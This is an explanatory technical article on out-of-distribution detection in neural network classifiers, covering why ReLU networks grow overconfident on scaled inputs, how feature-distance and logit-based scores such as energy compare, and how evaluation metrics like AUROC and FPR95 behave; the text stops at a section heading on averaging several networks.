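# Why softmax confidence fails far from the training data, and when feature distances do better

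## Classifiers, confidence scores and what "far from the data" means

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. For each input it produces one positive number per class, and these numbers add up to 1. People usually read them as probabilities, so they take 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" to mean that the picture probably shows a cat. This design assumes that no classes exist besides those in the training data, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The assumption often fails in practice. A network trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", since it has no other labels.

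Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. OOD detection is the task of catching OOD inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's label. The simplest detector flags an input when its largest class probability, the softmax confidence, is low. This works more often than one might expect, but the confidence can be badly misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%. Another approach ignores the probabilities and measures how far the network's internal description of an input lies from its descriptions of the training data. Following one image through a network shows how the two approaches can disagree.

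### From pixels to probabilities

Take a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grey-scale digits. The image has 28 × 28 pixels, so to the network it is a vector x of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets, and replaces every negative entry of the result with 0. That last operation, max(0, t), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus an offset. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the output of layer k as

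g⁽ᵏ⁾(x) = max(0, W⁽ᵏ⁾ g⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(x) + b⁽ᵏ⁾), starting from g⁽⁰⁾(x) = x,

and point out that the convolutional and residual layers of modern image networks fit the same scheme, because they too are linear maps.

The last of these layers outputs a vector of features, φ(x). *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) examined networks including a ResNet18 (a common mid-sized image network) with 512 features for 10 classes, and an EfficientNet with 1,280 features for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Training shapes the features so that a linear layer can separate the classes. It doesn't reward keeping a full description of the image, and much of what could distinguish a 7 from a shoe may be gone by this point.

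One more linear layer turns the features into logits, f(x) = Wφ(x) + b, with one logit per class. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials,

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

With three classes the arithmetic looks like this:

| Logits | Exponentials | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 7.39, 2.72, 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
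| 102, 101, 100 | the same three, each times e¹⁰⁰ | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 22,026, 148, 1 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 |

Adding 100 to every logit changes nothing, because the factor e¹⁰⁰ appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Multiplying every logit by 5 changes a great deal. Both facts are easier to see after dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(fₖ):

pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(fₖ − fⱼ))), summing over the other classes j.

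Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. If the largest logit exceeds every other by a wide enough margin, the confidence is close to 1, regardless of the overall level of the logits or what produced the margin. The margin need not be very wide, because the exponential grows so fast. Hendrycks and Gimpel say this fast growth is why classifiers rarely spread their probabilities evenly over the classes when the input is OOD.

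The margin between the logits of classes k and j is (wₖ − wⱼ)·φ(x) + bₖ − bⱼ, where wₖ is the row of W for class k. It is zero on the boundary between the two classes in feature space and grows in proportion to the distance from that boundary. So softmax confidence measures how far φ(x) is from the boundaries between classes. The positions of the training features affect it only through their past influence on W and b. A point can therefore be far inside the region classified as "7" and also far from the features of any real 7.

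### Scores, thresholds and how to read them

An OOD detector consists of a score and a threshold. If an input's score reaches the threshold, the detector rejects the input as OOD; otherwise it keeps the classifier's label. In this report, a higher score always means a more unusual input, so the softmax score is the negative of the confidence.

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced softmax confidence as a baseline for this task, and it became the model for a family of logit-based scores, which need only f(x). The other family, distance-based scores, uses φ(x). Its best-known member comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They computed the mean feature vector of each training class and scored a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean. This distance gives more weight to deviations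 in directions where the training features vary little. Their full method combined distances from several layers and added a small perturbation to the input. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that later work has mostly kept only the features just before the logits. Both kinds of score can run on a trained network without retraining it.

Two numbers summarise how well a score separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. For example, a test set might hold twenty in-distribution images with scores 1 to 20 in steps of 1, and four OOD images with scores 5.5, 15.5, 25 and 30.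 A threshold of 19.5 accepts nineteen of the twenty in-distribution images, or 95%. It also accepts the OOD images at 5.5 and 15.5, so FPR95 is 50%. Pairing every OOD image with every in-distribution image gives 80 pairs. The OOD image has the higher score in 5 + 15 + 20 + 20 = 60 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the score of 15.5 rises to 18.5, the AUROC rises to 0.79 and FPR95 stays at 50%. If it then rises to 20.5, FPR95 halves to 25%, while the AUROC rises only to 0.81.

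AUROC and FPR95 can therefore give very different impressions of the same detector. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.90, which sounds good, but it accepted about 68% of the house numbers at the 95% threshold. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 and an FPR95 of 95%.

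Detection can work fairly well even when confidence on noise is 91%, because it depends on how inputs rank by confidence. In that same experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90, which means that a real digit received higher confidence than a patch of noise nine times out of ten. High confidence on an OOD input prevents detection only when it is as high as the confidence on ordinary inputs.

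Papers disagree about which class is "positive" in "false positive rate". *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on graph data, defines FPR95 as the rate at which in-distribution inputs are wrongly flagged once the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the toy example, catching at least 95% of the four OOD images means catching all four, and the threshold needed to do that also rejects fifteen of the twenty ordinary images. FPR95 is then 75%, compared with 50% under the first definition, even though the scores are identical. AUROC is the same under either convention.

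Neither number depends on how rare OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an excellent FPR95 of 10% catches 90 of them but also rejects 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, so most of its alarms are false.

### Three meanings of "far"

Papers on this subject constantly use the phrase "far from the training data", and they use it for at least three different things.

For Hein and colleagues, an input far from the data is a scaled one. They take some x, multiply it by a number α, and let α grow without limit. They prove that, under a mild condition on the network, the softmax confidence then tends to 1 for almost every x. Data without an upper limit can contain such inputs. For example, if weights in the training data were in grams, a table of weights entered in milligrams is a scaled input with α = 1,000. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply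 to images. The 784 pixels of the handwritten 7 must stay between 0 and 1, so no valid image lies farther than √784 = 28 from the all-black one, and an image whose brightest pixel is already at 1 cannot be scaled up.

Pearce and colleagues use "far" for an unfamiliar input, one of normal magnitude whose content does not occur in the training data. Their typical example is a picture of a shoe or a coat given to a digit classifier. They say that this differs from the scaled inputs of the theorem, and they doubt whether a digit with magnified pixel intensities should count as OOD at all. Their doubt seems fair, since brightening a 7 does not change which digit it is. What counts as unfamiliar is also partly a matter of choice. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a dog classifier because the label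 "dog" is still right. Valdenegro-Toro would count a dog of a breed missing from the training set as OOD.

In the remaining sense, an input x is far from the data when its feature vector φ(x) lies far from the feature vectors of the training data. This distance depends on the network as well as the input. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained several networks on digits and then gave them all the same pictures of clothing. In the feature space of a ResNet-18 whose layers they had constrained to preserve distances better, the clothing lay well away from the digits. In two networks without that constraint, the clothing and the digits overlapped.

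The labels "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" are also used inconsistently. Valdenegro-Toro defines them by distance in feature space, and *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise describes far-OOD inputs as those whose features lie far from the training data. When the training set is CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues define them by image content, so other photographs of objects are near and digits or textures are far. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes make content hard to compare, they use how well existing detectors perform. The claim that distance-based scores detect far-OOD inputs is therefore nearly true by definition if "far" refers to features, but an empirical finding if it refers to content.

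A result about one kind of "far" may not hold for another. The theorem about scaled inputs doesn't apply to a coat at ordinary brightness, and a method that scores well on a benchmark of coats may still fail on inputs scaled by α = 1,000. An unfamiliar input can have features far from those of the training data or in the middle of them.

### Which class, or any class at all

Low confidence can have two different causes. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. The classifier should be unsure which class is right, because people who write like that sometimes mean one and sometimes the other. This is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data will not remove it. A digit classifier should also be unsure whether a picture of a coat belongs to any of its classes, because nothing in its training bears on coats. This is epistemic uncertainty,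 and adding coats to the training set would reduce it.

Softmax probabilities only compare the known classes with one another. They must add up to 1 over those classes, so no share is left for "none of these", and the maximum can be low only when two or more classes have similar probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset to show the effect of this limitation. They mixed ordinary MNIST digits with deliberately ambiguous ones for training and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The entropy of the softmax output, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, separated clear digits from ambiguous ones well. On clothing it took almost any value, and for a given OOD input it could be low in one trained network and high in another trained on the same data. In the constrained network, the density of training features around φ(x) separated clothing from digits but did not separate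 clear digits from ambiguous ones.

The same confusion occurs with real photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet photographs that show several objects, so that more than one label is correct. These images are in-distribution, but logit-based scores barely separated them from images of classes outside ImageNet, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

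Textbook treatments, including Valdenegro-Toro's, conclude that a good OOD detector needs a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues disagree. They take epistemic uncertainty to mean uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as in-distribution data accumulate, even though OOD inputs remain just as common. When they fitted a Bayesian final layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made its OOD detection worse. Part of the disagreement is about the definition. Mukhoti and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty at a point x as high when x is unlike anything in the training set and lower once x is added to it. Under that definition, training a digit classifier on more digits would not reduce its uncertainty about a coat. But the experiment is still evidence that a better estimate of the weights will not, by itself, reveal whether any known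 class is right.

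## Why a ReLU network becomes certain as its input is scaled up

A hidden unit is active when its ReLU passes a number on and inactive when it outputs 0. While the same units stay active, every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Hein and colleagues base their proof on this. As α grows, the set of active units for the scaled input αx eventually stops changing, and each logit then changes at a constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, so softmax gives that logit's class a probability close to 1.

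### Linear regions

A network with two inputs, two features and two classes is enough to show every step. Its features are φ(x) = (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)) and its logits equal its features, so W is the identity matrix and b is zero. The signs of x₁ and x₂ determine which units are active, and this divides the plane into four quadrants. In each quadrant the logits are Vx for a different matrix V:

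| Quadrant | Active units | Rows of V | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | both | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | x₁, x₂ |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | first | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | x₁, 0 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | second | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0, x₂ |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | none | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0, 0 |

The same bookkeeping works for a network of any size. For a given input, multiplying by a diagonal matrix Σ⁽ᵏ⁾, with a 1 for each active unit of layer k and a 0 for each inactive one, has the same effect as applying the ReLU. With two hidden layers the logits are then

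f(x) = WΣ⁽²⁾(W⁽²⁾Σ⁽¹⁾(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾) + b⁽²⁾) + b.

Multiplying this out gives f(x) = Vx + a, where V = WΣ⁽²⁾W⁽²⁾Σ⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾ and the vector a is the sum of all the terms that contain an offset. Functions of this form are called affine. V and a depend on x only through which units are active, so all inputs with the same active units share the same V and a.

A linear region is a set of inputs with the same activation pattern. Each hidden unit adds one linear inequality to the region's definition, because the input to its ReLU must be either positive throughout the region or non-positive throughout. In a network with N hidden units, each region is therefore an intersection of N half-spaces. This makes it a convex polytope, possibly unbounded, so the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. There are at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

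In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) illustrate a small network with two inputs, three units in the first layer and one in the second. Each first-layer unit has a straight line as its boundary, and the three lines divide the plane into 7 regions. The second-layer unit's boundary is straight inside each region but bends wherever it crosses one of the lines. It passes through 6 of the regions and splits each in two, which makes 13. The number of regions grows exponentially with the input dimension, and nobody could list them all for a network that classifies photographs, but the proof only requires that the number is finite.

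### A ray stays in its last region

The points αx with α > 0 form a ray from the origin through x. Hein and colleagues prove in Lemma 3.1 that every such ray eventually enters a linear region that it never leaves.

Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a region therefore cannot return to it. With R regions, the ray can change region at most R − 1 times, and after the last change it stays where it is. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) calls this final region the "outer linear region".

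Following the ray layer by layer shows how far out this happens. A first-layer unit with weights w and offset b receives α(w·x) + b, which is a straight line in α and so changes sign at most once, at α = −b/(w·x). The first layer's pattern is fixed beyond the largest of these values. From there on, each second-layer unit also receives a straight line in α, with at most one sign change left, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. The final region starts farther out when offsets are large and slopes are small. The two-feature network has no offsets, so each of its rays lies in a single region from the start. If its second feature were max(0, x₂ − 3), the ray α(2, 1) would have one active unit up to α = 3 and two beyond it.

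### Confidence in one class tends to 1

Theorem 3.1 combines the lemma with the softmax function. Suppose that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Then for almost every x there is a class k whose softmax probability at αx tends to 1 as α tends to infinity.

For the proof, take the region where the ray ends, with its V and a, and write vₖ for row k of V. Once α is large enough,

fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ·x) + aₖ.

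The number vₖ·x is the rate at which logit k changes with α. Let k be the class with the highest rate. Its margin over any other class j is

fₖ(αx) − fⱼ(αx) = α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + aₖ − aⱼ.

The first term grows without limit and the rest is constant, so every margin tends to infinity. Each exponential in pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(fₖ − fⱼ))) then tends to 0, so pₖ tends to 1. The highest rate does not have to be positive. If all the logits fall as α grows, the one that falls most slowly becomes the largest, and the confidence still tends to 1.

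On the ray α(2, 1), the two-feature network has logits 2α and α, and so a margin of α:

| α | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 10, 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 20, 10 | 0.99995 |

The gap between the confidence and 1 shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. A two-class network reaches 99.9% confidence at a margin of 6.9. With ten classes, a margin of 9.1 over every other class is always enough to reach that level, and with a hundred classes, 11.5 is enough. In the variant with max(0, x₂ − 3), the margin beyond α = 3 is α + 3. The offset adds 3 to the first class's margin, which soon becomes small relative to α.

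The argument holds for random weights as well as trained ones, and it doesn't use the training data. A scaled-up input ends up far from that data because any finite training set lies within some fixed distance of the origin.

### When the conditions fail

"Almost every" excludes the directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate. If rows vₖ and vⱼ differ, the inputs with vₖ·x = vⱼ·x form a hyperplane, which has zero volume, and there are only finitely many such hyperplanes. In the two-feature network, the tie is on the diagonal, where x = α(1, 1). Both logits equal α there, so the confidence stays at 0.5 however large α is. Directions near a tie satisfy the theorem, but confidence rises slowly along them. For x = α(1.01, 1), the margin is 0.01α, so α must be about 690 for the confidence to reach 99.9%.

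The condition on identical rows excludes a whole region of inputs, not just a line. For x = α(−2, −1), both units of the two-feature network are inactive, so V consists of two rows of zeros and both logits stay at 0. The confidence is 0.5 at every α, as it is throughout the lower-left quadrant. This network therefore does not strictly meet the theorem's condition. But the proof treats each region separately, so identical rows in one region affect the conclusion only for rays that end there.

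Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless its output is constant. The small example loses a quarter of the input space because it has so few units. In a layer of n units with independent random weights, symmetric around zero, the chance that a given direction eventually switches all of them off is 2⁻ⁿ. That is a quarter for two units and negligible for the hundreds of units in an image network. Trained weights are not random, so this argument makes the conclusion plausible for trained networks but does not prove it.

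The condition is also slightly stronger than the proof needs. Two identical rows don't affect the result if a third class's logit grows faster than both, and regions that don't extend to infinity are irrelevant. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore restate the result in terms of the leading class alone. They draw a three-class network with a single input x. For large positive x, two logits rise at the same highest rate, so neither class's probability can approach 1. For very negative x, a single class leads and its probability tends to 1. To escape the theorem, a network would need such ties in every region that extends to infinity. They consider this highly unlikely because ordinary training doesn't enforce it, and Hein and colleagues say that how to enforce it is completely open.

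Confidence can still be high when the two leading rows are identical, because the margin between those classes is then the constant aₖ − aⱼ at any distance. A margin of 0 gives a two-class confidence of 0.5, and a margin of 5 gives 0.993.

### Scaling only part of an input

In practice, an input is more likely to have one extreme coordinate and otherwise ordinary ones than to be scaled up as a whole. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict the severity of a patient's disease from a brain scan and the date of the scan. Their training scans date from 2005 to 2008. A scan from 2025 may look much like the earlier ones, but its date is far outside the training range.

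Hoffmann and Klein extend the theorem to the case where only some input coordinates are scaled. The fixed coordinates contribute a constant to every first-layer unit, which can be merged into the unit's offset. This leaves a smaller ReLU network whose only inputs are the scaled coordinates, so the original theorem applies. Hoffmann and Klein also report that saturation is not confined to the limit, since in their synthetic and real data it had already set in a few years beyond the dates of a patient's earlier scans.

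The extension requires the rows of V to differ in the scaled columns, which is a stronger condition than the stated one that the rows differ. For example, in the upper-left quadrant of the two-feature network, the rows are (0, 0) and (0, 1), which differ only in the second column. If x₂ is fixed at 1 and x₁ = −α, the logits are 0 and 1 for every α, so the confidence stays at 0.73.

The lemma also holds for a ray from any point p, because the convexity argument doesn't depend on the starting point. On the ray p + αu, the logits are eventually αVu + (Vp + a), so the entries of Vu are the rates at which the logits change, and differences between these rates dominate as α grows. If u is zero in the fixed coordinates, the corresponding columns of V don't affect the rates.

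Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, earlier studied the scaling of a single coordinate, with hospital data in mind. They require V to have no zero entries, so that every logit responds to every coordinate. This is much stricter than requiring the rows to differ, and the two-feature network violates it in all four quadrants. But it still allows ties, where two logits respond to a coordinate at the same rate. They therefore reach a weaker conclusion, that the class probabilities settle at fixed values as the coordinate grows, and moving further from the data then no longer changes any uncertainty measure computed from them.

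### How much scaling trained networks need

The theorem does not specify how large α must be, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNets on three sets of colour photographs: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). They then generated images of uniform random noise and, for each one, searched for the smallest α ≥ 1 at which the network's confidence reached 99.9%. Scaling pushes most of these images outside the valid pixel range, so in a further test they projected the scaled images back to values between 0 and 1 and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence.

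| Training data | Median α for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% after projection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The medians come from 10,000 trials. The search always succeeded, as the theorem predicts, and the scaling factors are small. On MNIST, making the noise 1.5 times as bright was typically enough. Entering a value in milligrams instead of grams scales it by 1,000, far more than any factor in the table.

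The theorem does not imply the results in the last column, because projection replaces every value above 1 with 1 and so moves the image off the ray. At the median α for SVHN, projection changes about 96% of uniformly distributed values, leaving a nearly white image with a few darker specks. At the median α for MNIST, it changes a third of them. The projected images are valid and resemble nothing in the training data, yet the networks classify almost all of them with high confidence. However, a deliberate search produced these images. On smoothed noise without any scaling, the same networks had average confidences between 0.46 (MNIST) and 0.83 (CIFAR-10), so the column is poor evidence about confidence on unfamiliar images of normal magnitude.

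On valid images, each network's confidence has a maximum below the limit of 1, because logits are continuous functions of the pixels and the margins between them are bounded when pixel values are bounded. This maximum offers little protection, since a margin of 10 already gives a confidence of 0.99995 with two classes. Vernekar and colleagues point out that high confidence on a bounded domain needs only one logit that is sufficiently larger than the rest.

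Training against noise raised the median α on three of the four datasets, but the network's confidence still approaches 1 as the input is scaled up. In a classifier built from radial basis functions, the logits approach zero far from the data, so the class probabilities approach equality.

### Which architectures the theorem covers

The proof has three steps: the network is affine on finitely many convex regions, every ray eventually stays in one of them, and the margins then grow linearly along the ray. Components of modern networks other than plain ReLU layers affect these steps in different ways.

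**Convolution and pooling.** The argument also holds for convolutions, skip connections and average pooling, because they are linear operations. Max pooling outputs the largest of a few numbers. Linear inequalities determine which number is largest, just as they determine which ReLUs are active, so max pooling adds more regions but leaves them convex and finite in number. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) restates the theorem for networks with all these components.

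The theorem also covers the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. The leaky ReLU removes the exception in the example. With a constant of 0.01, the input α(−2, −1) gets the logits −0.02α and −0.01α. The second logit is larger by 0.01α, so the confidence in the second class reaches 0.99995 at α = 1,000.

During training, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each feature over the current batch of inputs and divides by the standard deviation. At test time it normally uses averages stored during training, so it computes γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where only z varies. This is an affine map that can be merged into the neighbouring layer's weights and offsets, so the proof still holds.

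*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) lists normalisation layers in general among the things that bound a network's activations. This is wrong for batch normalisation at test time, because a value a thousand times larger than usual comes out roughly a thousand times larger. It would be right if the layer recomputed its averages from the test batch and the entire batch were scaled by the same factor α, because α would then cancel.

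Many newer networks replace the ReLU with the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), tΦ(t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its graph is a smooth curve close to the ReLU's. A GELU network is not affine on any region, so the first step of the argument fails as stated, and Rocha and colleagues warn that results about ReLU do not automatically extend to smooth activations. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, which might suggest that a whole network does the same.

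They tested this by fitting GELU networks to the function x² between −3 and 3. One network had 64 units, 34 with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. The first group determined the output for large positive x and the second for large negative x. The output grew linearly in both directions, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 behaved like this. In the remaining one, every input weight had become positive, so for very negative x all units were inactive and the output levelled off, as in the lower-left quadrant of the two-feature network.

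The result also holds for a GELU classifier, which has no linear regions, if a ReLU network with the same weights meets the theorem's conditions. GELU and ReLU never differ by more than 0.17, so after the first layer the outputs of the two networks differ by at most 0.17 per unit. Each further layer multiplies the existing difference by fixed weights and adds at most another 0.17 per unit, so the logits differ by no more than some constant, however large the input. If the margins of the ReLU network grow without limit, so do those of the GELU network, and its confidence tends to 1 as well. The same reasoning works for Swish, whose largest difference from ReLU is 0.28. It doesn't work for the sigmoid, which levels off on both sides and keeps the features bounded. Vernekar and colleagues still found many confident predictions far from the data in sigmoid networks, though fewer than with ReLU.

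**Layer normalisation.** This layer normalises each input by its own statistics. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard formula for a vector x with d entries and mean x̄:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − x̄)/s(x) + β, with s(x) = √(‖x − x̄‖²/d + ε).

Here γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Because s(x) depends on the input, the network is no longer piecewise affine. The last step of the argument also fails, because the normalised vector (x − x̄)/s(x) is always shorter than √d, however long x is. If the only path to the logits runs through such a layer, the logits are bounded and the confidence cannot exceed some fixed value below 1.

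The ceiling can be very high, however. Adding a layer normalisation with γ = 1, β = 0 and a negligible ε between the features and logits of the two-feature network turns the features (2α, α) into (1, −1) at every α, so scaling the input leaves the confidence at 0.88. With γ = 5, the features become (5, −5), and the confidence stays at 0.99995.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a related result for regression. They consider infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, and average over random initialisations. The average output stays within a bound for all inputs if the network has a layer normalisation anywhere, but for some training sets it grows without limit if the network has none. In their experiments on one-dimensional curves, using networks with 128 units per layer, the outputs of plain ReLU networks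 continued in a straight line beyond the data, while those of normalised networks levelled off. They also prove that no single bound covers all the weights that minimise the training loss, so the size of the bound depends on how training selects the weights. Layer normalisation alone therefore does not determine whether a classifier's confidence ceiling is 0.88 or 0.99995.

An attention layer replaces each token (a vector for one image patch or one word) with a weighted average of linear transformations of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over scores computed from pairs of tokens. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) finds that the output is generally not affine on any open set. Exact linear regions exist only in the limit where all of each token's weight is on a single other token. The first step of the proof therefore fails for attention, and Lemma 3.1 does not apply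 because it needs linear regions.

Confidence may still grow with input scale in networks that use attention. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) proves that, for attention layers without additive terms, scaling the input by α multiplies the output by α if the attention weights don't change. The paper uses this to show that the predicted class stays the same. Confidence still grows, because the margins are also α times larger. In a single layer without normalisation, the attention weights are nearly constant for large inputs, because the scores grow with the square of α and almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest score. The output therefore grows roughly in proportion to α.

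In practice, transformers normalise their tokens, which bounds the magnitude of the input to an attention layer, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes. But the skip connections carry the unnormalised tokens past each layer, and *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* identifies these connections as a source of sensitivity to scale. In the transformers it examined, training partly compensated by making the attention outputs longer than the vectors on the skip path.

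The effect on confidence therefore depends on the network's final layers. Many vision transformers apply a final layer normalisation just before the logits, which bounds them as described above. Without it, and with a classifier that averages over all tokens, the skip path would carry a term proportional to α directly to the logits, while each normalised layer could add only a bounded amount. For almost every direction in which that term's contribution differs between classes, the margins would again grow linearly and the confidence would tend to 1.

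## Other logit scores and repairs to the output

A detector can compute several scores from the logits besides softmax confidence, and not all of them saturate. For large enough α, the logits of a scaled input αx are fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, so the rates vₖ·x determine how any logit-based score behaves as α grows. Some scores fail in the same way as softmax confidence, while others fail or succeed depending on the sign of the highest rate. Changing the network or its training can help more, but the known repairs come with quite different guarantees.

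### Temperature and entropy

Temperature scaling divides every logit, and therefore every margin, by a number T before the softmax. People usually choose T so that a network's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out data. On the ray α(2, 1) of the two-feature network, the margin becomes α/T, so with T = 10 the confidence reaches 99.9% at α = 69 instead of 6.9. For any fixed T, the confidence still approaches 1 as α grows.

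With two classes, temperature scaling cannot improve a detector, because it changes the confidences without changing their order. With more classes, the order can change. At very high temperatures, the order depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit, but that gap also grows in proportion to α.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, tried temperature scaling on pairs of easily confused classes, with uniform noise multiplied by 100 as the OOD inputs. For the CIFAR-10 pair, it lowered the average confidence on the noise from 98.9% to 97.6% and left the AUROC at 0.11, far worse than chance. For the MNIST pair, the AUROC rose from 0.002 to 0.45, probably because of rounding rather than better detection. In single-precision arithmetic, a two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds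 about 17. The chosen temperature had raised the confidence on real digits from 99.9% to 100.0%, so many digits were probably tied with the noise, and ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

The entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is 0 when one class has all the probability, so it tends to 0 as the input is scaled up. On the ray α(2, 1) it falls from 0.58 at α = 1 to 0.04 at α = 5 and 0.0005 at α = 10. Any other continuous score computed from the class probabilities has the same problem, since it approaches the value it takes for a perfectly certain prediction.

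### Maximum logit and energy

The maximum logit and the log-sum-exp, log Σ exp(fⱼ), also depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The negative log-sum-exp is called the energy. High energy or a low maximum logit marks an input as unusual.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log Σ exp(fⱼ) = fₖ − log pₖ for every class k. When an input is scaled by α, log pₖ tends to 0 for the leading class, so the log-sum-exp and the maximum logit become practically equal. Both change roughly as α times the highest rate. If that rate is positive, both scores rise without limit, and the scaled input eventually scores as more familiar than anything in the training set. If it is negative, they fall without limit, and the input is eventually flagged at any threshold.

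The class probabilities do not reveal which case applies. Adding the same vector to every row of W adds the same number to every logit, which changes the energy but none of the probabilities. Here are three versions of the two-feature network that make identical predictions:

| Rows of W | Logits at α(2, 1) | Confidence at α = 10 | Energy at α = 1 | Energy at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2α, α | 0.99995 | −2.3 | −20 |
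| (½, −½) and (−½, ½) | α/2, −α/2 | 0.99995 | −0.8 | −5 |
| (0, −1) and (−1, 0) | −α, −2α | 0.99995 | 0.7 | 10 |

The energy rises with α only in the last version. In the lower-left quadrant, where both features are zero, it stays at −0.7 in all three versions.

Ordinary training tends to make the highest rate positive. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the class probabilities, so plain gradient descent on it leaves the sum of the rows of W unchanged. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. If the rows sum to zero, as in the middle row of the table, the rates of the logits also sum to zero in every direction, so the highest rate must be positive unless all of them are zero.

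A loss that acts on the energy can change this. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, took networks fine-tuned to give low energy to training images and high energy to a set of unrelated images, and tested them on uniform noise multiplied by 10,000. With MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as training data, the energy score accepted 100% of this noise at the 95% threshold. With Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it accepted only 38%. Negative rates in some directions would explain the exception, though the paper does not report them.

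The maximum logit keeps growing, so it still reflects the scaling. A detector could use this by rejecting unusually high values as well as low ones, but the standard scores are used with only one threshold.

### Averaging several networks

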